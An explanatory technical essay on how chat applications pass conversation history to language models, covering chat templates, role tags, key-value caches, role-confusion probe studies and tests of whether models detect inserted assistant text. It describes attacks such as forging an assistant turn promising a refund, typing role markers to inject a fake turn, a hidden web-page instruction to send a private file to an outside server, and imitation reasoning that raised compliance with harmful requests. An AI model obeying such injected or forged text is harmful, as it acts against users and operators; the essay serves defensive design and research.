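A user can rewrite the model's replies if the browser holds the conversation. This hardly matters in a private writing tool, but it matters a great deal when the application acts on what the history contains. For example, a shop's customer could change an assistant turn to read "I have approved your refund" and then ask for the money. Forged assistant turns can also weaken a model's refusals.

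Such an application should keep its own copy of the conversation on its server and accept only the newest user message from the browser. The server should treat that message as plain text, whatever it contains. Green warns that applications with a chat interface must stop users from inserting their own reasoning blocks into the conversation.

If the server can't store conversations, the developer can use the authentication code from the illustration with a key of their own. The server calculates a code for each reply before sending it to the browser, and checks the codes when the history comes back. The code should also cover an identifier for the conversation, so a user can't move replies from one conversation to another. The codes catch a user's edits to earlier text, but they don't stop the user from sending back an older, shorter version of the same conversation. They also don't protect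 against the developer, who holds the key.

It helps to keep two versions of each conversation. One is an unaltered record of every response, including its reasoning blocks and the provider's identifier. The other is the working copy that the client sends to the model, which the application may shorten or correct. If someone asks whether the model wrote 418, the developer can compare the two.

The shop should check its order database before it pays any refund, because even an unaltered assistant turn may contain a promise the model had no authority to make.

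## What the model receives: one sequence of tokens

The client sends a list of messages, but a language model takes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a number. The chat template turns the list into this sequence and adds role tags, which show where each message begins and ends and whose it is meant to be. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to widely used software for running open models, says that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens".

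### From messages to tokens

Commercial providers apply the template on their own servers, out of the client's view. One template that anyone can follow is harmony, which OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models. In the altered-answer example, the client sends the question about 17 × 24, an assistant turn that reads 418, and the instruction "add 10". Harmony turns the assistant turn into this sequence:

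| Order | Content | Token number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens a message | 200006 |
| 2 | The word "assistant" | 173781 |
| 3 | Marker that introduces a channel | 200005 |
| 4 | The word "final", for an answer meant for the user | 17196 |
| 5 | Marker that opens the content | 200008 |
| 6 | 418 | Ordinary text |
| 7 | Marker that closes the message | 200007 |

The channel separates answers from reasoning. User messages have the same structure but no channel, and a system message comes before everything else. After "add 10", the template adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. To create a prefill, the software leaves the closing marker off the last assistant message, so the model continues that message.

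### Why users normally cannot type a role tag

In harmony, "assistant" is an ordinary word that any user can type. It acts as a role only because it follows token 200006, which typed text should never produce. The tokeniser, the program that converts text into token numbers, should treat everything inside a message as ordinary characters. If a user types the written form of token 200006, the model should receive several ordinary tokens for the brackets, bars and letters.

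This protection depends on the application. In common open software, the template first writes all the messages into one string, which the tokeniser then converts into numbers, as Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains. The tokeniser therefore has to convert written-out markers into reserved tokens. A marker that the user typed is in the same string as the template's own markers and is spelled the same way, so the tokeniser converts it too unless the application has removed or disguised it.

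A customer in the refund example could exploit this with a single message. The customer types a question, a closing marker, the opening of an assistant message, "I have approved your refund", another closing marker, and the opening of a new user message that asks for the money. The model receives three messages, the second of which is labelled as the assistant's. Storing the history on the shop's server doesn't prevent this, because the customer doesn't need to change the stored history. The application can prevent it by converting the text of each message to token numbers separately, with marker recognition turned off, and then joining the numbers.

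### Why no question can separate two identical histories

From the tokens it has received, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Write *x* for the whole input and *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ for the tokens of a reply. The probability of that reply is then a product:

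P(*r* | *x*) = p(*r*₁ | *x*) × p(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) × … × p(*r*ₖ | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁).

Suppose the model wrote 418 in history A, while in history B it wrote 408 and the client changed it to 418. Both histories give the same *x*. With the same model and settings, every factor in the product is the same for A and B, so each possible reply has the same probability in both.

Questioning the model only adds more tokens. If the user adds "Did you write this?" to both histories, the two sequences are still identical, and so are the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the model gives the same answer in both cases, the sequences remain identical, so the same argument applies to every later question. Asking the model to search its memory or reason at length makes no difference, because the reasoning also starts from the same tokens.

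For somebody who has already weighed the evidence in the text, the reply therefore leaves the odds where they were:

P(A | *x*, *r*) / P(B | *x*, *r*) = P(A | *x*) / P(B | *x*).

The model's reply can point out a clue in the text that a person missed, but it can't add evidence about authorship that the text lacks. If the text leaves A and B equally likely, a judge who relies on the model's answers will be right half the time on average.

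The argument does not apply if only one history includes the model's original reasoning, because the tokens then differ.

### The key-value cache

One might object that if some of the computation that produced 408 survives, the model's internal state could differ from the state it would reach by reading a 408 that someone else typed.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys of the earlier tokens to calculate how much weight each one gets, and combines their values using those weights. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and prompt caching keeps them between requests.

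The cache is large. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, put it at 136 kilobytes per token, or about 70,000 numbers. It could easily pass for a private memory of the writing. But each key and value follows from the vector *h* that represents the token at that layer:

key = *R*ₚ N(*h*) *W*_K,  value = N(*h*) *W*_V.

Here N rescales the vector, *W*_K and *W*_V are fixed weights, and *R*ₚ is a rotation that depends on the token's position. The model computes the vectors in each layer from those in the layer below, and the lowest vectors from the tokens. It could therefore recompute everything in the cache from the text. When Qasim and colleagues removed the cache from six small models and recomputed everything at each step, the models produced exactly the same tokens, in tests of 30 tokens with no random sampling.

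Servers also look up stored states without regard to who wrote the text. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, identifies each block of its cache by a hash, a short value computed from the tokens in the block and all the tokens before it, according to its guide *Automatic Prefix Caching*. If a developer types exactly the text that a model wrote a minute earlier, the server can reuse the states it stored when the model wrote it.

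The server can also lose those states even when the client has changed nothing. If the model reasoned before writing 408 and the template drops old reasoning from the next request, the server has to compute new states from a history without that reasoning.

### Rounding differences

On real hardware, stored and recomputed states can differ slightly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may not exactly equal *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a server that generates text token by token may add numbers in a different order from one that processes the whole text at once. In a controlled comparison of three models, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that running with or without the cache changed the chosen token about 1% of the time in 16-bit arithmetic and never in the more precise 32-bit arithmetic. Their main result was that all 31,500 pairs of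 runs diverged, but the probabilities with and without the cache differed about a hundred times more in those runs than in the controlled comparison, so something besides rounding probably contributed.

The experiment closest to the objection is in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026). A 14-billion-parameter model worked on 200 science questions. Partway through each one, Lorup made two copies of the model's state. One copy kept the cache from the model's own writing, and the other rebuilt it from the same tokens in a single pass. In 16-bit arithmetic, the copies went on to write different text for 166 questions, typically diverging after about 88 tokens, but they got almost the same number of answers right (93 and 95). When Lorup swapped the caches in some of the diverged cases, each copy wrote what the other had written before. The live state can therefore change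 the exact wording of what follows, although in 32-bit arithmetic all 200 pairs matched.

In principle, rounding could leave a trace that shows whether the server generated a text token by token. But the trace would only show how the server processed the text, not who wrote it. Lorup also fed finished text to the model one token at a time, and in all 12 cases the resulting cache matched the one from live generation bit for bit. If a server processed a forged turn this way, it would reach the same state as if the model had written the turn.

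Ordinary server conditions also produce rounding differences. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, studied points where two tokens had been almost equally likely to come next. In the main test, resending the text changed the continuation within 32 tokens at 22.8% of these points. Repeating a run from the stored state changed it at 7.9%, because the order of the additions also depends on how the server batches requests. Matteson then tested 395 points with software that keeps the order fixed, and every measured difference disappeared. None of these experiments tested whether a model could detect or report the rounding differences.

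### Models that carry a hidden state

In a standard transformer, the finished state of one token never reaches the lower layers of the next. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) added a connection that carries it there. They also trained the model to process meaningless filler tokens instead of writing out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it solved 21% of school mathematics problems when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The gain disappeared when they set the carried state to zero, so that state evidently held reasoning that never appeared in the text.

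Identical tokens still give identical states, apart from rounding, because the carried state starts at zero and each later value depends only on the tokens so far. The server can therefore rebuild that state if the client resends everything, including fillers. This argument would fail if the server instead deleted the reasoning from the history but kept a state computed from it. Two conversations with the same remaining text could then lead to different replies.

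### What role tags mark

The sequence of tokens includes tags that mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's. An assistant turn that reads "418" is therefore a different sequence from a user turn that reads "418", and a model can treat the first as its own answer and the second as the user's claim. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the input as a single stream that the tags divide into roles. The tags indicate who is speaking, how to interpret the text and what to write next, although models don't always follow them.

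The template turns the role the client chose for each message into a tag. The tag is the same whoever wrote the text, and nothing else in the sequence shows who did.

### How training gives the tags their meaning

The tags have no meaning for a model until training connects them with particular kinds of text. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models built from the same base model, but they were trained with different tags. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses tags to mark the beginning and end of each user message, while Zephyr-7B uses a tag for each speaker. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong tags.

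During this training, the software shows the model complete conversations and adjusts its weights to make certain tokens more probable. It measures the error with a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ *m*ᵢ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

The mask *m*ᵢ is commonly 1 for tokens in assistant turns and 0 for all other tokens. In the arithmetic conversation, the model still receives "What is 17 × 24?" as context, but the software trains it to predict "408", not the question. If the model gives "408" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.001, it would add about 6.9 and change the weights much more.

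So the model learns to reply to user text rather than produce it. People or other models often wrote the assistant turns in the training conversations, so the model learns to associate the assistant tag with the kind of text an assistant should write. This training doesn't teach the model that it wrote whatever follows the tag.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and the software rewards the better ones, comes closer to basing training on who wrote each token. Hugging Face explains that the loss should then cover exactly the tokens the model generated, not the results of its tool calls. The training software selects those tokens with a mask, but the model never receives the mask as input, in training or afterwards.

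### How a model's own turn comes back changed

Even an honest client rarely returns exactly the tokens the model produced. In OpenAI's harmony format, the model ends its answer with token 200002, which tells the software to stop generating. OpenAI instructs developers to replace this token with the ordinary closing marker, 200007, before adding the answer to the history, and to drop the old reasoning except during tool use.

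The tokens of an answer can also change when it is sent back to the model. Most chat interfaces return text, which the server converts into tokens again for the next request, and the same text can correspond to several token sequences. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, the model generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the tokeniser later splits it into "HAV" and "ING". This causes problems in reinforcement learning, because the software may then train the model on tokens the model didn't generate.

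Retokenising also erases a possible clue to authorship. A tokeniser splits a given text in one standard way, so an unusual split suggests that a model generated the word. Once the server retokenises the text, a word arrives as the same numbers whether the model wrote it or a developer typed it. Keeping the original numbers would not prove who wrote the word either, because a client that can send token numbers can send any split.

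Agent frameworks make larger changes. When a model writes a tool call, the framework converts it into structured data and later writes it out again as text. vLLM warns that this can alter the spacing and sometimes correct errors, so the next request may contain a valid call where the model wrote a faulty one. The template may also change an old turn when a new message arrives. For example, Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call that has no reasoning, then removes it once the tool's result is added. Hugging Face tested 19 model families for such changes after tool results and found only this one.

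Small differences between an earlier turn and the model's original output are therefore normal and do not show that anyone has tampered with the history.

A developer who runs an open model can check what it receives. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the exact token IDs of both the input and the reply. These are worth checking after a change of framework, because Microsoft warns in the documentation for its agent-training toolkit that identical requests can reach the model as substantially different tokens. According to the same documentation, OpenAI's public API does not return token IDs, so a developer who uses it can't inspect the sequence.

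## How far role labels can be relied on

A role tag is only a few tokens at the edge of a message, so it has an effect only if the model treats the message's text accordingly. Developers want models to rank system instructions above user requests, ignore instructions found in web pages, and treat assistant turns as their own earlier words. Experiments on open models suggest that training only partly achieves this. The style of a text often affects the model's internal state more than the tag does.

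Ye and colleagues describe what each tag should indicate to the model. A user tag marks outside text that needs a reply and may be hostile. A tool tag marks outside information that the model should use but never obey. An assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it can trust and continue.

They also suggest that roles exist to keep conflicting aims apart. For example, reasoning needs to be free to explore dead ends, while an answer should be short and clean. If a model wrote both in one message, training that rewarded brevity would also penalize exploration. Separate roles let developers train each kind of text for its own purpose. Similarly, separate user and tool roles keep instructions apart from data.

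### The developers' rules on authority

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that assigns authority levels to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

Text from any other source ranks lowest. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a newsletter review of the 2024 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and tool. By default, that version treated quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information, even if they contained instructions. The order in the February 2025 version ended with "untrusted text", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

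OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, although the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties. A new subsection covers the use of context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should use earlier conversations and memories to help it understand what people want.

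Neither of the orders Mowshowitz lists includes assistant turns. An assistant turn that reads "I have approved your refund" is therefore at most evidence of what happened earlier, not an instruction from anyone with authority.

An assistant turn can still carry the user's authority when the user's reply refers to it. Suppose the model proposes archiving three old files, and the client changes the saved proposal to deleting them. The user's screen still shows the original, and the user types "yes, go ahead". The instruction comes from the user and has the user's full authority, but the altered turn determines what it means, so a model that follows the chain of command perfectly would delete the files.

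*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document by Askell and Carlsmith, names three "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the users. Claude's own earlier text is not among them. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so it asks Claude to give each party appropriate trust and weight.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI also says the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, which includes the tag but not whether the client chose it correctly.

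### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues built role probes to find out which role a model assigns to a text, regardless of how the text is tagged. A role probe is a small classifier that estimates a token's role from the model's internal state at that token.

To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of general text, each 1,024 tokens long, and put every passage inside system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The five versions of each passage differed only in their tags. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data because user messages have user tags and also sound like user messages, so the probe could learn to recognise either the tags or the style.

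Position could also have revealed the role. Many reasoning models produce a block of reasoning before the answer, so the answer appears later in the sequence. The researchers added random filler text to the other versions to even out the positions.

At each layer of the model, the probe turns the internal state *h* of a token into a probability for each role *r*:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ).

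Training sets the weights *w*ᵣ and the constant *b*ᵣ for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probe is linear, so for each role it measures how far the model's internal state points in one particular direction. Ye and colleagues call the probability of reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability of user text "Userness". They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

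### When style and tag disagree

The case study is a short conversation about tomato growing between a user and gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. Ye and colleagues ran the probes on it once with the correct tags, once with no tags, and once with the whole conversation inside user tags. The table gives the average probability that the probes assigned to each text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
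|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User message | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With the correct tags, the probes clearly distinguished the roles, and user and assistant text scored only 3% and 5% as reasoning. Removing the tags hardly changed the results, even though the probes had learned to detect only tags. In the third version, every message was labeled as a user message, yet the reasoning scored only 2% as user text and the assistant's answers 1%. So text that sounds like reasoning puts the model in much the same internal state as a reasoning tag does.

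The researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models, because a result from a single conversation could be a fluke. They put each whole conversation inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. A model that relied on the tags would have scored near zero in the columns for tool tags.

| Model | User text in user tags | User text in tool tags | Assistant text in assistant tags | Assistant text in tool tags |
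|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. Their figures support a weaker claim, that style usually outweighs the tag. Tool tags still had some effect, raising the probability that user-style text was tool text from at most about 5% to between 9% and 20%.

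Percentages near 100 can also hide a large effect. In an invented example, a token's style adds 4 to the logarithm of the odds that it is user text, and a user tag adds another 2. The odds are then e⁶, or about 400 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If a tool tag subtracts 2 instead, the odds are e², or about 7 to 1, a probability of 88%. The token still counts as user text, but changing the tag has cut the odds more than fiftyfold. These figures are close to the scores for gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-120b the tag mattered far less, and the odds fell only from about 7.5 to 5.8.

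The probes also leave out the tag tokens, which remain in the input and which the model can use directly when it writes its reply. A low score for the tagged role therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the information in the tag. Only the model's behaviour shows whether it uses that information.

The last two columns of the table need careful reading when a client writes the assistant turns. The researchers had each model write all the assistant answers itself so that they tested its native style, and they did not compare those answers with another author's text under the same tag. The probes measure whether a text resembles an assistant's answer, so a developer's imitation might score just as high.

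### From confusion to compliance

Role confusion matters mainly if it leads models to follow instructions they should ignore. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page in which they had hidden an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the instruction the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it, which differed in formatting and in what they implied about the instruction's source. Before the model wrote anything, they used the probes to measure how strongly it registered the instruction as user text.

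Over 1,000 attempts, the model followed the instruction 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The instruction was worded the same way every time, so its wording can't explain the difference.

Some versions may have been more persuasive and also happened to raise the score, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that controlled for the source each version claimed. The score still predicted compliance, with a coefficient of 6.0 and a standard error of 1.3. On the score's scale of 0 to 1, a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 corresponds to about six times the odds of compliance. But the researchers changed the surrounding text and never altered the internal state directly, so some other property of the text could still drive both the score and the behaviour.

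The researchers found a similar pattern with outside text that imitated a model's own reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time without such an imitation and about 60% of the time with one. Nonsensical justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so compliance evidently did not depend on the quality of the argument. When the researchers rewrote the imitations in ordinary prose with the same content, compliance fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitations scored higher as reasoning (79%) than the model's real reasoning (68%).

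### Position and system text

Models also follow system prompts less reliably as the prompts get longer. Ye and colleagues looked for the cause in gpt-oss-20b. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens from the start. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily for later text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%.

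This is probably because the system message nearly always comes first in training conversations, so a model can learn to treat early text as system text without relying much on the tag.

Ye and colleagues also tested 160 conversations in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. They used the ratio of the system score to the user score to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. Given one conversation in which the model followed the user and one in which it followed the system prompt, comparing their ratios would correctly identify which was which 74% of the time. Comparing the number of tokens would do so 59% of the time, and guessing 50%.

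The result is relevant to Anthropic's recent models, where clients can add system messages partway through a conversation. A model that behaves like gpt-oss-20b would probably give these messages less weight than the original system prompt, even though they have equal authority. Training with system messages in many positions could remove this tendency, so developers who rely on late system messages should test them on the model they use.

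### What the results say about larger models

Ye and colleagues probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe needs access to a model's internal state, so outsiders can't run one on the leading commercial models. A larger model might also represent roles in a way that a linear probe misses.

In the behavioural tests, imitation reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, but between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family, which had additional safeguards. It also succeeded on 92% of requests to GLM-4.6, 84% to Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% to MiniMax-M2. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem.

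The lower rates for GPT-5 suggest that safeguards help, but they don't show whether those models recognise roles better or have just learned to spot suspicious requests. These figures also can't be applied to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. The tests show that a model can score almost perfectly on standard safety tests and still misjudge where a text came from.

### Training models to respect roles

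In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an explicit instruction hierarchy, so that they would follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The chain of command sets out a similar ranking. Later tests gave mixed results. Ye and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, which found that moving instructions between roles often left the models' output unchanged.

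Identical output could mean that the model does not register the role, or that it registers the role but does not use it. The probes suggest the first explanation, at least for gpt-oss-20b.

Training can also appear to work for the wrong reason. Wang, Jiang, Yu and Huang (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that fine-tuning a model to keep roles apart can teach it shortcuts based on position. For example, suppose every training conversation starts with a system instruction to translate the user's text, and the user's text contains a different instruction. A model can get every case right by obeying whichever instruction comes first, without using the system tag. The developer can find out whether the model relies on the tag or the position only by moving the system instruction. The scores for gpt-oss-20b with a late system prompt are what one would expect if it had learned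 this shortcut.

OpenAI has since trained a model through self-play to attack its other models, so that the company can fix the flaws it finds before release (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI's latest models had already reached the ceiling on commonly used robustness tests, so a high score on those tests is weak evidence that a model will resist a new attack.

Ye and colleagues doubt that training on attacks can solve the problem. They argue that it teaches a model to recognise known patterns, so each new attack needs new training. It also has side effects. If a model learns to distrust anything resembling reasoning but can't tell where the text came from, it has to distrust its own reasoning too. Similarly, a model that learned to suspect assistant turns would have to doubt a genuine 408 as well as an altered 418.

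This objection may be too pessimistic. If the attacks in training vary enough in wording, style and position, the tag may be the only clue that works for all of them, and training could then teach the model to rely on it. Developers could run role probes before and after training, as Ye and colleagues propose, to check whether a defence changes how the model represents roles or only adds to the patterns it recognises.

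### Adding the role to every token

Developers can also change the model's input by attaching the role to every token. An ordinary tag marks only the edges of a message, so the middle of a long web page may be thousands of tokens from the nearest tag.

A model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the tokens. In a simple version of the design, the model adds a second list for the role:

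*v*ᵢ = E(*x*ᵢ) + S(*r*ᵢ).

Here E(*x*ᵢ) is the usual embedding of token *i*, and S(*r*ᵢ) is the same for every token with role *r*ᵢ. The word "delete" would then enter the model as a different list of numbers in a user message than in a tool result. The server supplies the role separately from the text, so nobody can imitate S(*r*ᵢ) by typing.

Ye and colleagues place two proposals from 2025 in this family, *Instructional Segment Embedding* by Wu and colleagues and *ASIDE* by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, but they did not run their probes on either. A clearer signal should help, but the model still has to learn to use it. If style and role always agree in the training data, the model can keep relying on style and give the added numbers little weight. The training data would need cases where style and role conflict, such as a tool result containing a user-style command that the model should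 not follow.

Only the company that trains a model can add such embeddings, so they do not help a developer who uses the model through an API. They also would not show who wrote an assistant turn, because the server would still take the role from the client's label.

### Using roles in practice

Role labels influence models, and models distinguish the roles clearly when a message's tag matches its style. A developer should therefore use the correct role for each message and build the application so that a model that confuses roles can't do much damage.

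Text from a web page, a file or a database belongs in a tool result. If the application has no tools, the developer can put the text in a user message, enclose it in quotation marks or a structured format such as JSON, and state where it came from. Information that the client looks up itself, such as the travel application's booking, should also go in a tool result.

Outside text should never go into a system or assistant message. For example, an online marketplace might copy product descriptions into its system prompt so that a chatbot can answer questions about them. Because sellers write those descriptions, any seller can then write text with the authority of a system instruction. Pasting a description into an assistant message is a subtler mistake, because the model may treat the seller's claims as its own conclusions. If the chatbot fetches the description with a tool, the seller's text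 is at least correctly labeled as a tool result.

The system prompt should be short, with the most important instructions early. The evidence for this comes mainly from one model, but following the advice has no downside.

Ordinary software outside the model needs to enforce permissions. In the web-page experiment, the agent's task was to summarise one page, but it also had a command line, a file of credentials and an open internet connection. If the program that ran its commands had blocked access to the file, every attempt would have failed, however much the instruction resembled a user's request. A low success rate is not an adequate substitute, because an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

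The same applies to approvals. Before an agent deletes files, the application should show the user the actual command and file names, taken from the tool call it is about to run. The user's "yes" then refers to what will happen, regardless of what an earlier assistant turn contains. This would have revealed the altered proposal to archive three files.

Permissions do not help against outside text that contains no instruction. Ye and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that a model could pick up the enthusiastic tone of a product page and become more likely to recommend the product. A developer of a shopping assistant could test this by replacing each page with a plain list of specifications and checking whether the recommendations change.

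## Asking a model whether it wrote a turn

Asking a model whether it wrote an assistant turn can't establish who did, because the same text produces the same answers whoever wrote it. But the text may contain clues, and researchers have begun to measure how well models use them. Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish inserted or edited assistant text from its own output. They use "prefill" to mean any inserted assistant text, including a complete earlier turn.

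### How a model could guess

Suppose that clients alter one assistant turn in a hundred. Before anyone reads a given turn, the odds are 99 to 1 that the model wrote it. The turn then proves to contain text that is 1,000 times likelier to come from another source than from the model. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

odds that the model wrote it = 99 × 1/1,000 = 0.099.

This corresponds to a probability of 0.099/1.099, or about 9%.

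Small differences in probability can produce a factor of 1,000 because they multiply over a long passage. If each token of a 50-token answer is on average 15% more likely under the other source, the whole answer is 1.15⁵⁰, or slightly more than 1,000, times as likely. An answer of "418" is too short for differences of style to build up this way.

A model can easily estimate part of this ratio because it computes a probability for every possible next token as it processes text. A low probability is weak evidence by itself, since any particular long passage is improbable. Judging whether the model wrote the passage also requires knowing how likely other sources are to write it and how often clients alter turns. Models don't necessarily make this calculation, and experiments suggest that they often use rougher comparisons.

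### Comparing a turn with what the model would have written

G. and Lindsey looked for signs that models recognize their own text even when they aren't asked whether they wrote it. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next tokens and high when it spreads it widely. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the other four. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap before its chat training.

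When G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether it had written a turn, it seemed to use a different mechanism. They told it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that the opening was not its own. The researchers then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. In four of five topics, the probability of reporting an insertion fell below 1%. The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it reported whether the opening was its own. When the model had chosen a food freely, swapping in the keys and values from the haggis request could also make it report that its answer was not its own.

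Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activity representing bread to the model's internal state while it read the sentence. Claude now tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly of the Claude models tested, but Lindsey calls this kind of self-knowledge "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

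In both experiments the model apparently compares the turn with what it would have said. This is a sensible way to guess, but it tests how likely the model was to write the turn rather than whether it did. Text typed by a developer will pass if it matches what the model was likely to say, and a genuine answer may fail if it came out oddly because the software happened to pick an unlikely token.

### A test with trivial preferences

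Tests of prefill awareness have to separate it from ordinary good behaviour. If a researcher inserts "I want to take over the world" and the model objects, it may only be objecting to the content. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which it always chose the same option, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

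They then inserted text as the opening of the model's reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer followed by a user request for a final choice. Half of the insertions argued for the option the model usually rejected, and half for the one it preferred.

In the main test, the model under study had written the inserted text itself, in a separate request that specified which option to favour. "Not me" was therefore correct only in the sense that the model had not produced the text in the test conversation. The test was hard because the style was largely the model's own.

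Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. Detection means the model answers "not me" when asked in a later message whether any of its earlier text was inserted. Resistance means its final choice differs from the one the inserted text supported, whether or not it mentions anything odd. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the insertion opposed its preference. The last column comes from a variant in which the writer of the insertion had five of Claude's ordinary answers to imitate.

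| Inserted text | Flagged when asked | Flagged, but went along | Not flagged, but resisted | Flagged after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% | 6% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% | 0% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an answer that nobody had touched. To combine the two kinds of success, Wang and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions flagged and the share of untouched answers accepted:

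(35% + 100%) / 2 = 67.5%, or about 68%.

A model that always answered "me" or answered at random would score 50%. Claude scored 68%, but still missed about two insertions in three.

For a developer, a reply of "not me" is much stronger evidence than a reply of "me". If clients alter one turn in a hundred and the model catches 35% of them, a reply of "me" lowers the chance of an alteration only from 1% to about 0.65%. A reply of "not me" still calls for some caution, because zero false alarms in 652 answers would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, only about 41% of the "not me" replies would be correct.

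Other models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the opposing insertions in its reasoning, far more than the larger Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none. Some of these models could detect a large enough change in style. Gemma flagged 96% of insertions rewritten in a babyish internet dialect, but only 1% of those in capital letters with rows of exclamation marks.

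### Why better prompting raised detection to 95%

The standard question required an immediate answer. When Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering, it caught about 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Detection also improved when the question explained how insertion works and listed warning signs, but got worse when the question never mentioned tampering.

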